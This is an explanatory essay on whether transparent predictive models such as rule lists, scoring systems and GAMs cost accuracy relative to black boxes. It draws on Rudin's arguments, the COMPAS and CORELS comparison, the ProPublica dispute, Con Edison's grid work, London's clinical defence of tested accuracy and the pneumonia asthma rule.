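# Transparent models and predictive accuracy: what seeing a model's logic is worth and why it is hard to measure

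## Transparent models, black boxes and predictive cost

A predictive model is a calculation that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. A hospital can enter a patient's age, blood pressure and test results to estimate the chance of a stroke. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again after release. Some models fit on an index card, and a doctor or judge can work through them by hand. Others have thousands or millions of steps that nobody can follow, or belong to a company that keeps the formula secret. If a model that people can't read predicts better, someone has to decide whether being able to read the model is worth the extra mistakes. This choice matters most in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously harm a person if they are wrong,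 such as a diagnosis, a loan refusal or a bail ruling.

Most current models are built by supervised learning. A computer program adjusts the model until its outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible, and users then apply the model to new cases. The output is often a probability, which a separate rule turns into an action, such as "offer a scan to everyone above 10%". Models trained this way learn correlations. For example, an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs might learn to label everything orange a basketball (Lipton, 2018, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

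### Measuring accuracy

A model can match its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. Boston University's *Generalization*, a set of course notes, illustrates this with a ninth-degree polynomial whose curve is so "wiggly" that nobody would expect it to fit further data from the same source. Researchers therefore split their data, train the model on one part and count its mistakes on the rest, the held-out data. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out cases, the error is

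$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the facts about case $i$, $y_i$ for its true outcome and $\ell$ for the penalty on a mismatch. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error is simply the share of cases the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right.

This figure is a fair estimate of the error on new cases only under certain conditions, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) spells out. The held-out cases must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. On 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models may well be due to chance. The population condition can easily fail,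 for example when a hospital buys new scanners or a lender moves into a new region, and the new cases differ from those the model learned from. This is called distribution shift. The basketball classifier would score very well on held-out pictures from its own collection but misclassify pumpkins.

Plain accuracy also misleads when an outcome is rare. If 2% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everybody is 98% accurate but useless. A common alternative is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The AUC doesn't depend on the risk threshold at which the hospital later chooses to act. Google's *Classification*, a page from its machine learning course, recommends the AUC for comparing two models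 as long as the data are roughly balanced between the two outcomes. The AUC also depends on which cases are in the sample. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a model for in vitro fertilisation whose developers reported an inflated AUC because their sample included many obvious cases that any model would rank correctly.

Public agencies often care about a narrower measure than overall accuracy. A school that can tutor a quarter of its pupils wants to know what share of the pupils it picks really are at risk of failing. That share is the precision among the top-ranked 25%. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues used this measure alongside overall accuracy on two public-policy problems, predicting student failure and house prices. Black-box models did better only on precision, and on overall accuracy they performed about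 as well as transparent models. The gap a study reports therefore depends partly on the measure it uses.

### Models a person can read

A transparent model, which many papers call an interpretable model, is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The decision tree is the easiest to picture. It is a series of questions in which each answer sends the case down a branch, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A small tree for bail might predict rearrest if the defendant has more than three prior arrests. Otherwise, it would predict rearrest if the defendant is under 21 and no rearrest if not.

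A rule list is a tree with all its branches on one side, a short sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies settles the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one for data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm named CORELS found it by minimising

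$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty on length. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Scoring systems add up a few whole-number points. In a screening score for sleep apnea that Rudin and colleagues reproduce, a patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 screens positive. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and goes for a test. Without hypertension, she would score −2 and would not be sent for one. Some scores come with a table that converts points into risk. In a five-line score for rearrest within three years, which Rudin prints,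 a total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Such scores are old, and a readable one can still be bad. A parole score from 1928 gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

The generalized additive model, or GAM, is the most flexible of the four. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, and $g$ is a fixed conversion that puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions add up. In a GAM for diabetes, the risk is a baseline plus a curve for blood glucose plus one curve for each further input, and a doctor can plot every curve and see where it climbs. A scoring system is a GAM whose curves are flat apart from a few whole-number steps. The price of this form is that inputs cannot easily act in combination. If a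 drug is dangerous only for old patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug, a tree can express that in four questions, while a GAM in practice handles a few pairs of inputs and little beyond them.

### Two kinds of black box

The usual competitors drop such limits. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each built to correct the errors left over by the earlier ones: the first tree adds 0.30 to a patient's score, the second subtracts 0.12, and so on to the five-hundredth. Anyone can read a single tree. Nobody can hold the sum in mind, because the trees mix the inputs in different combinations. (If every tree uses just one input, the trees for that input add up to a single curve and the ensemble is a GAM after all. This is in fact one of the standard ways to build a GAM.)

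A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total and passes the result on. A network with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 15,100 weights, and large networks have billions. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) classes neural networks as black boxes, along with random forests, which average many decision trees, because even experts in the field of application have trouble understanding how these models behave.

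A model may be a black box because it is complicated or because it is secret, and Rudin distinguishes the two. When a model is complicated but public, outsiders at least know its variables and the form of its calculation, and they can probe it. When a model is secret, they may be unable even to run cases through it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner does not disclose the formula. Judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the model if the owner published it. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but does little about complexity. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because outsiders can easily reconstruct a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to complicate it. *How the machine thinks* adds technical illiteracy as a further source of opacity, since even a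 short, public formula can mean nothing to the defendant whose score it produces.

### What counts as seeing how a model works

Lipton objects that people call models "interpretable" without saying what they mean, and distinguishes several meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work out the model's output by hand, in reasonable time, from the inputs and parameters. This can be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one case. A decision tree with a thousand leaves is too big to take in, but a single patient may pass through only ten of its questions.

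Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and step must have a meaning that someone can put into words, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Those meanings can still mislead. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the weight on flu vaccination when predicting flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who reads a positive weight as cause and effect could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

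Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges on a single solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. Algorithmic transparency may reassure an engineer who has to retrain a model every month, but it does not help a patient understand a diagnosis.

Distinguishing these senses of transparency makes the usual ranking of model types less certain. Lipton argues that a linear model with a very large number of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with three inputs and four hidden units has 16 weights, and a person with a calculator can run it in a few minutes, whereas a linear model with 5,000 inputs has 5,000 weights. A claim of transparency therefore has to be about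 a particular model, of a particular size, with meaningful inputs.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a sentence, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the result, or a set of similar past cases. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable machine learning* that restricting a model's form can lower its predictive accuracy, whereas explaining a finished model leaves its predictions unchanged. But the explanation may misdescribe what the model has learned. Murdoch and colleagues call its faithfulness to the model "descriptive accuracy". A transparent model largely avoids this problem because the calculation itself is the explanation.

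### Predictive cost

The predictive cost of transparency is the accuracy lost by using the best available transparent model instead of the best available model of any kind. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, gives the formal version. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models on offer, $\mathcal{H}_C$ those that meet the demand for transparency, and $L(h)$ the error of model $h$. Then

$$\text{cost} = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_C} L(h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h) \geq 0.$$

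Requiring a model to be transparent cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because the larger set of models already includes every transparent one. The loss in accuracy can easily be zero or close to it, which happens whenever at least one transparent model is in the Rashomon set, the group of models that predict almost as well as the best.

Real comparisons only approximate this, because researchers compare the models they managed to train, and a weak training method can make a whole class of models look bad. Rudin and colleagues report that on Monk 2, a classic test dataset, the 1984 algorithm CART built a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.44% of held-out cases, while a newer algorithm, GOSDT, found a tree with 9 leaves that was right on 73.15%. Compared with a hypothetical black box with 75% accuracy, the first tree would suggest a predictive cost of 5.6 percentage points and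 the second a cost of 1.9. A comparison can also understate the cost. If the black box has fitted noise in its training data, the transparent model may be more accurate on held-out cases, which would make the measured cost negative. The size of a gap on one dataset is also a poor guide to its size on another. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how, for image classifiers, the ranking of models tended to repeat from one dataset to the next while the accuracy figures did not.

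If a transparent model is one percentage point less accurate than a black box, it makes 100 more errors over 10,000 decisions, say 2,100 instead of 2,000. That is a net figure, because the two models may misjudge different people. If they share 1,700 errors, the transparent model misjudges 400 people whom the black box would have judged correctly, and correctly judges 300 whom the black box would have misjudged. For the school that can tutor a quarter of 10,000 pupils, losing one percentage point of precision means that 25 more places go to pupils who did not need them. A drop in AUC can't be converted into a number of errors until someone sets a threshold. Counting errors also treats a missed tumour and a needless biopsy as equal, although their harms differ.

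Researchers disagree about whether transparent models are usually less accurate. Bell and colleagues describe one camp that takes accuracy and readability to be inversely related and another that finds the trade-off rare in practice. Rudin, of the second camp, calls the necessary trade-off a myth, while Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to placate institutions that distrust new methods. The benefit of transparency is also unsettled. Fazelpour observes that people typically want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as safety, trust or public accountability. If so, doctors, judges and loan officers who can see a model's logic should make better decisions than those who cannot, and the improvement should be measurable. But perhaps a court owes a defendant a reason that the defendant can read and contest, even if reading it changes no decision. In that case,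 counting errors would not fully measure what transparency is worth.

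## The case for transparent models in high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against using a black-box model for a high-stakes decision when a transparent model predicts equally well. She thinks such a transparent model can nearly always be built with enough effort. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, power supply and credit, she had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her claim is strongest for tables of data where every column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of past offences. If she is right, people seldom have to choose between accuracy and transparency, and those who use black boxes usually accept their drawbacks without gaining accuracy.

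### Explanations that differ from the model

Rudin objects to keeping a black box and attaching a post-hoc explanation, which many developers prefer to using a transparent model. If an explanation reproduced the model's whole calculation, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must depart from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them.

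Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can misstate how the model produced them. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and prior offences alone. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person is black", although the black box never uses race. Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which pixels matter to the network but not how it uses them.

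Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept that this may hold for methods that only compare inputs with outputs. Other methods draw on the network's internal structure, and researchers can test how faithful they are. In one such test, a heat-map method called Grad-CAM passed and another, Guided Backpropagation, failed. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault. In an example from Rudin herself, a network that read chest x-rays had picked up the word "portable" on the images, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She grants that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Her argument is a sound objection to offering a defendant an approximation as the actual reason for a score, but it doesn't show that engineers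 should stop using explanations to look for faults.

### Facts outside the database

Judges often have relevant information that a model doesn't use. COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending whose formula is secret, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves. In Broward County, Florida, a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences got a score of 1, the lowest risk. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission. They could see it if the formula were public.

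A visible formula also lets a judge adjust the score for facts it leaves out. In the five-line score for rearrest that Rudin prints, being aged 18 to 24 adds one point, a total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 0 means 26.9%. Suppose a 22-year-old defendant has a total of 1 and has just finished a drug treatment programme. A judge who thinks the programme lowers the risk about as much as youth raises it can take off a point and arrive at 26.9%. A judge who sees only "6 out of 10" from a secret formula doesn't know what a point stands for, or whether the formula has already counted the programme. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, think such a judge has two main options, which are to ignore the score and rely on unaided judgement, or to follow it more or less as it stands, so that a formula nobody in the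 courtroom understands settles the case.

In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Chouldechova (2020) agrees that transparency matters but thinks a simple public formula is not enough. Risk is only one part of a judge's decision, and no equation exists for the rest. A judge who can read the score must still decide how much risk justifies jail. Rudin describes what judges could do with a visible formula but offers no experiment showing that they would adjust it well. They might just as easily adjust it to fit a hunch. Rudin, Wang and Coker recognise this danger and suggest limits, such as letting judges lower the estimated risk but never raise it.

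### Errors in long forms

The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 entries, which come from defendants' answers and from criminal records. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a form is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

For the full 137 entries the result is 75%, the figure that Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, gives. The 1% is an assumption, not a measured rate. The number of entries is also in dispute. COMPAS's owner, formerly Northpointe and now equivant, says in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire assesses defendants' needs. But an input can combine several answers. From the company's documentation, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness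 in recidivism prediction*, count 26 questionnaire items behind the score for violent reoffending, and they later conceded that this score uses no more than those 26. The sum depends heavily on which count is right:

| Entries that affect the score | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 (most of the questionnaire) | 73% |
| 26 (items behind the violence score) | 23% |
| 9 (a short public score) | 9% |
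| 3 (age, sex and prior offences) | 3% |

An error on the form doesn't always change the decision. One slip in a sum of 26 items may change the total only a little, but in a three-rule list, typing 3 prior offences instead of 4 can reverse the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports that courts have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple score, and the man murdered a bystander after his release.

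Rudin's argument is stronger on what happens after a mistake. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry on his form only afterwards, and he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the entry had affected his score. Rudin, Wang and Coker point out that to show this he needed the formula as well as the inputs.

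### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Defendants get a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. It published the data, so anyone could test a rival model on the same people.

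Angelino and colleagues did so with CORELS. They divided 6,907 records into ten parts and ran ten rounds, building a list from nine parts in each round and testing it on the tenth. In most rounds CORELS found the same three rules. These match the list Rudin prints, except that the second rule covers people aged 21 or 22 instead of 21 to 23. In the remaining rounds CORELS added a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, with a medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending. The half-point gap means little, because each model's accuracy varied between the ten tests with a standard deviation of almost two points.

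Both models also made similar mistakes, wrongly flagging black defendants more often than white ones and wrongly clearing white defendants more often than black ones. A reader can work out a likely reason from the rule list, which counts youth and prior offences against a defendant. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. When Angelino and colleagues included race among the possible inputs, CORELS never used it.

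This result shows less about transparency in general than Rudin's side sometimes suggests. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be a transparent model if its owner published it, so the tie mainly shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate. Random forests did no better than CORELS on the same records, which is better evidence about complexity. The CORELS list was also trained and tested on data from the same county. equivant complained in 2018 that the makers of another simple rival had probably built and tested it on a single sample. The held-out tests are evidence that CORELS did not merely fit noise, but they can't show how the list would do in another county.

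Neither model predicts well, which weakens the comparison further. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. At the corrected rate, predicting "no new arrest" for every defendant would be right 63.8% of the time, and COMPAS, with the error rates ProPublica measured, would be right about 66%. When the best available models hardly beat a constant prediction, a tie between them is poor evidence about problems where good prediction is possible.

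### The dispute over ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica had collected the data to find out whether COMPAS treats black and white defendants differently. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white and 28% of black defendants had a low score. ProPublica then used a regression to hold age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending fixed, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

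The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016) concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's analysis rested on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias in COMPAS. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had neglected the different reoffending rates of Black and white defendants. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its regression had accounted for them.

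Rudin, Wang and Coker challenged the regression by trying to reconstruct part of COMPAS's secret formula. The company's guide for practitioners prints an equation in which the score falls with age in a straight line. But when they plotted the lowest score at each age, which often belonged to someone with no criminal record, the points formed a curve. It falls by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. A regression that gets the effect of age wrong can attribute part of it to race, because black defendants in Broward County were younger. They then subtracted the age curve from the scores and used a boosted ensemble to predict the remainder. Adding race to the inputs reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

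Rudin, Wang and Coker criticize ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the version ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age bands. Their objection still has some force, because those bands treat a man of 26 and a man of 44 alike. Their reconstruction also lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that no outsider can verify it. Northpointe replied that the equation printed in its guide was an informal description, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the formula transforms its variables. The three researchers took this as a sign that they were right about the curve.

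The dispute supports Rudin on one point. Experts who had the scores, the outcomes and the company's own guide could not tell whether the formula uses race or a proxy for it, while anyone can check a three-rule list in seconds. They also could not tell whether a typing error or the formula itself gave a score of 1 to a man with a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. But ProPublica measured the unequal error rates without seeing the formula, and CORELS, which is fully public, has a similar disparity. People need a model's outputs and the true outcomes, not just its formula, to find out whom its mistakes harm.

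### The New York power grid

The argument so far has been that transparency does not reduce accuracy. Rudin goes further and says it can make predictions more accurate, relying on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The utility, Con Edison, wanted to know which manholes were likely to catch fire or explode. Its data included cable records going back to the 1890s, free-text repair tickets and results from a new inspection programme. Such events are rare. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) describes a Bronx dataset from this project in which 132 of 23,217 manholes had a fire, an explosion or smoke in 2008.

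On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms the team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more, because it revealed problems in the dataset and false assumptions about how the records were produced, which the team corrected before retraining the models. Rudin reports "significant improvements in performance" but gives no figure, and says the most accurate final models were short and had meaningful inputs.

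A transparent model could end up more accurate than a black box if reading it helps people find errors in the data. In an invented example, a black box is right 80% of the time and a transparent model 79%. An engineer reading the transparent model notices that its predicted risk falls as cables get older, which makes no sense, and traces this to an error in merging two databases. After the error is fixed, the transparent model is right 83% of the time. A team that can't read its model may never find the error, leaving its accuracy at 80%. Rudin and colleagues argue that people should judge accuracy over the whole process of collecting, cleaning and modelling data. Most published comparisons hold the data fixed, so they miss this gain.

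But the gain comes from the better data, which a black box can use too. Once the engineer has repaired the database, someone can train a black box on it and perhaps reach 84%. The power-grid case is therefore a strong reason to build a transparent model during a project, but a weaker reason to use it at the end. Rudin could answer that data keep changing after a model goes into service, so someone has to keep reading the model. The case also has no comparison group, since no second team worked on the same records with black boxes and post-hoc explanations. Crook and colleagues say a fair comparison would give both approaches the same time and resources.

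### Two proposed rules

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever there is a transparent model that performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Instead of earning licence fees, the developer of a transparent model could receive a single payment and release the model to the public. Rudin expects such a rule to stop companies from selling secret scores for reoffending and possibly for credit. She concedes that if lawmakers applied it too broadly, companies might stay out of fields where their models would help.

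It is hard to establish whether an equally good transparent model exists, since a company that has searched badly can truthfully say it knows of none. CORELS partly solves this by proving that no other rule list built from the same candidate rules better balances errors on the training data against length. But the proof doesn't cover scoring systems or GAMs. Regulators would also have to choose how to measure performance, since two models can have the same overall accuracy but different precision among the highest-risk cases.

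Rudin's weaker proposal would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. A hospital could then compare their accuracy with the black box's before buying. A seller could still exaggerate the gap by making a half-hearted attempt at the transparent model. On the Monk 2 dataset, the choice between an old and a new tree-building algorithm alone changed accuracy by almost four percentage points. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but critics would need the data to build a better model. Even so, this proposal is more practical than her ban, because nobody has to prove that a better model doesn't exist. Neither proposal settles what a hospital should do if the best transparent model for a cancer diagnosis really is two percentage points less accurate. The ban would not apply, and the hospital would learn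 from the report only how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the transparent model.

### Trade secrets, gaming and labour

Companies that sell secret models have a financial reason to resist transparent ones. Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* quotes an equivant executive who called the algorithms "a core piece" of the business. Rudin admits that nobody has a clear way to make money from a model made of three public rules, and she sees policy as the only way around this obstacle. She argues, though, that secrecy separates profit from responsibility. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

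Northpointe answered that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but defendants do not have that access. In the *Loomis* case of 2016, a defendant challenged the use of a secret score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim because the score was only advisory. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett pointed out that a judge who uses the score understands the calculation no better than the defence does. By 2020, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker, Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent, so even this company saw a way to protect its property without secrecy. The trade-secret objection is weak for public decisions such as bail, where a foundation has already paid for a published alternative. It is stronger where a private firm must fund years of data collection and competitors could quickly copy the result.

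Another worry is that people will game a formula they can see. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who work to raise their credit score should also become better borrowers. This is true only if the inputs help to cause the outcome. Otherwise, an input can stop predicting well once people learn that it counts. If a bank published the exact threshold at which it blocks a payment as suspicious, fraudsters would stay just below it. In predicting reoffending, though, gaming is a bigger problem for COMPAS than for the rule list. Defendants can't change their age or easily hide a conviction, but they can lie about how hard it is to find a well-paid job, which is a question in COMPAS. Secrecy does little to prevent such lies, because, as The Appeal notes, the questionnaires and training manuals for secret tools are freely available.

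Transparent models also take more work. Finding the best short model is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field must choose meaningful inputs. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him. Many organisations employ nobody with the right training. Rudin answers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting, and better algorithms have reduced the work. CORELS found the best list for Broward County in less than a minute. Her answer is convincing when one model will serve thousands of defendants or patients, but less so for a small clinic that needs a model next month.

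Crook and colleagues agree that high stakes justify the effort but think the trade-off should include development time alongside accuracy and readability. A team with a fixed amount of time may have to give up some accuracy for readability, or the reverse, even if an excellent transparent model exists. They also doubt that such a model always exists. Rudin expects one because most datasets allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of which are probably simple. Crook and colleagues object that she gives no independent reason to believe this of every field. In image recognition and language, decades of work with hand-made inputs never matched the results of large networks that learned their own. They offer no comparable counterexample for tables of meaningful data, which include most bail and credit records.

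## The case for tested accuracy, and the reply from clinical practice

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Rudin's ban would not apply to it, because the black box is better than the alternative in this example.

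The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that people should talk about the 10% whom the AI surgeon fails. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients. An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose 80% of patients resemble the people in the training data and the AI cures 95% of them, but it cures only 70% of everyone else. Its overall cure rate is

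$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%.$$

If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, one patient in five is better off with the human.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay about this exchange, points out that the best choice depends on how much the two surgeons' failures overlap. If both fail only on the most severe tumours, and the AI can cure some that the human cannot, every patient should choose the AI. If instead the AI fails on tumours of unusual shape and the human fails on small ones, a hospital could cure more patients than either surgeon would alone by matching each patient to the surgeon who can cure them. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI fails to cure 100 and the human 200. If the failures are independent, both would fail on only 20 patients, so perfect matching would cure 98%. The human cure rate is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which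 may already exceed the AI's 90%.

Crawford's objection doesn't require a surgeon whose reasoning people can follow. As with COMPAS, outcomes alone can show whom the AI fails, if the hospital breaks them down by sex, race and type of tumour. The hospital needs enough patients in each group, and it has to think of checking the right groups. Until a hospital has these figures, the essay accepts that the patient should choose the AI.

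### Treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended a similar preference for accuracy by pointing to how medicine already works. People expect experts to explain their decisions, which is reasonable in some fields. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes involved. London thinks doctors seldom know this much about causes. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that patients got better.

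London then argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false. Another theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which also harmed patients. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because those who took high doses developed more cancer and died more often. In each case, a doctor could have given the patient a clear reason for the treatment. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide to whether a treatment works than a convincing explanation of why it should.

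He adds that a doctor's judgement is often a black box. Many patients differ from the people in clinical trials, for example because they are older or have several illnesses. For these patients, the doctor relies on associations learned from experience, which colleagues can't inspect and the doctor may be unable to describe. A model's advantage is that researchers can measure its accuracy and improve it step by step.

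London therefore wants regulators to treat a model somewhat like a drug, which they approve for a particular condition. Approval to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina would not cover deciding who needs an operation. Developers would state what their model is for and test it on data from several settings. They would then compare it with usual care in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the moment doctors start using the model. Afterward, hospitals would keep checking the model's accuracy as their patients and treatments change.

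If tested accuracy protects patients, choosing a less accurate model can injure them. Suppose a hospital network screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a cancer. A black box that detects 90% of the cancers misses 100, and a transparent model that detects 87% misses 130, so choosing the transparent model leaves 30 more cancers undetected. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when nobody has concrete assurance that the simpler model brings patients benefits that outweigh the risk. A hospital may still choose the transparent model if it can show such benefits, so London's position is mainly that those who prefer the simpler model have to supply the proof.

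The comparison with drugs is limited because an aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, whereas distribution shift can make a model less accurate from one hospital to the next without anyone noticing. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* mentions another popular comparison, with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which doctors use every day without being able to explain how the machine works. But engineers understand MRI scanners and can work out why an image has gone wrong, while nobody understands a large neural network in this way. London's repeated checks would reveal a fall in accuracy, though only after some patients had received wrong predictions.

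### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for transparency in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Several American institutions were testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and protect the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

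Neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight and converts the total into a probability. On a second dataset their AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, which was less accurate than the neural networks. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, which alarmed the researchers.

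The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. An admission system that followed the rule would have sent them home, where their risk of dying would have been much higher.

Nobody saw this rule in the neural network itself, but the team inferred that the network had learned it too, since it had trained on the same data and fitted them better. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining it without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about mistakes they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team decided to use only models that people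 could understand, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

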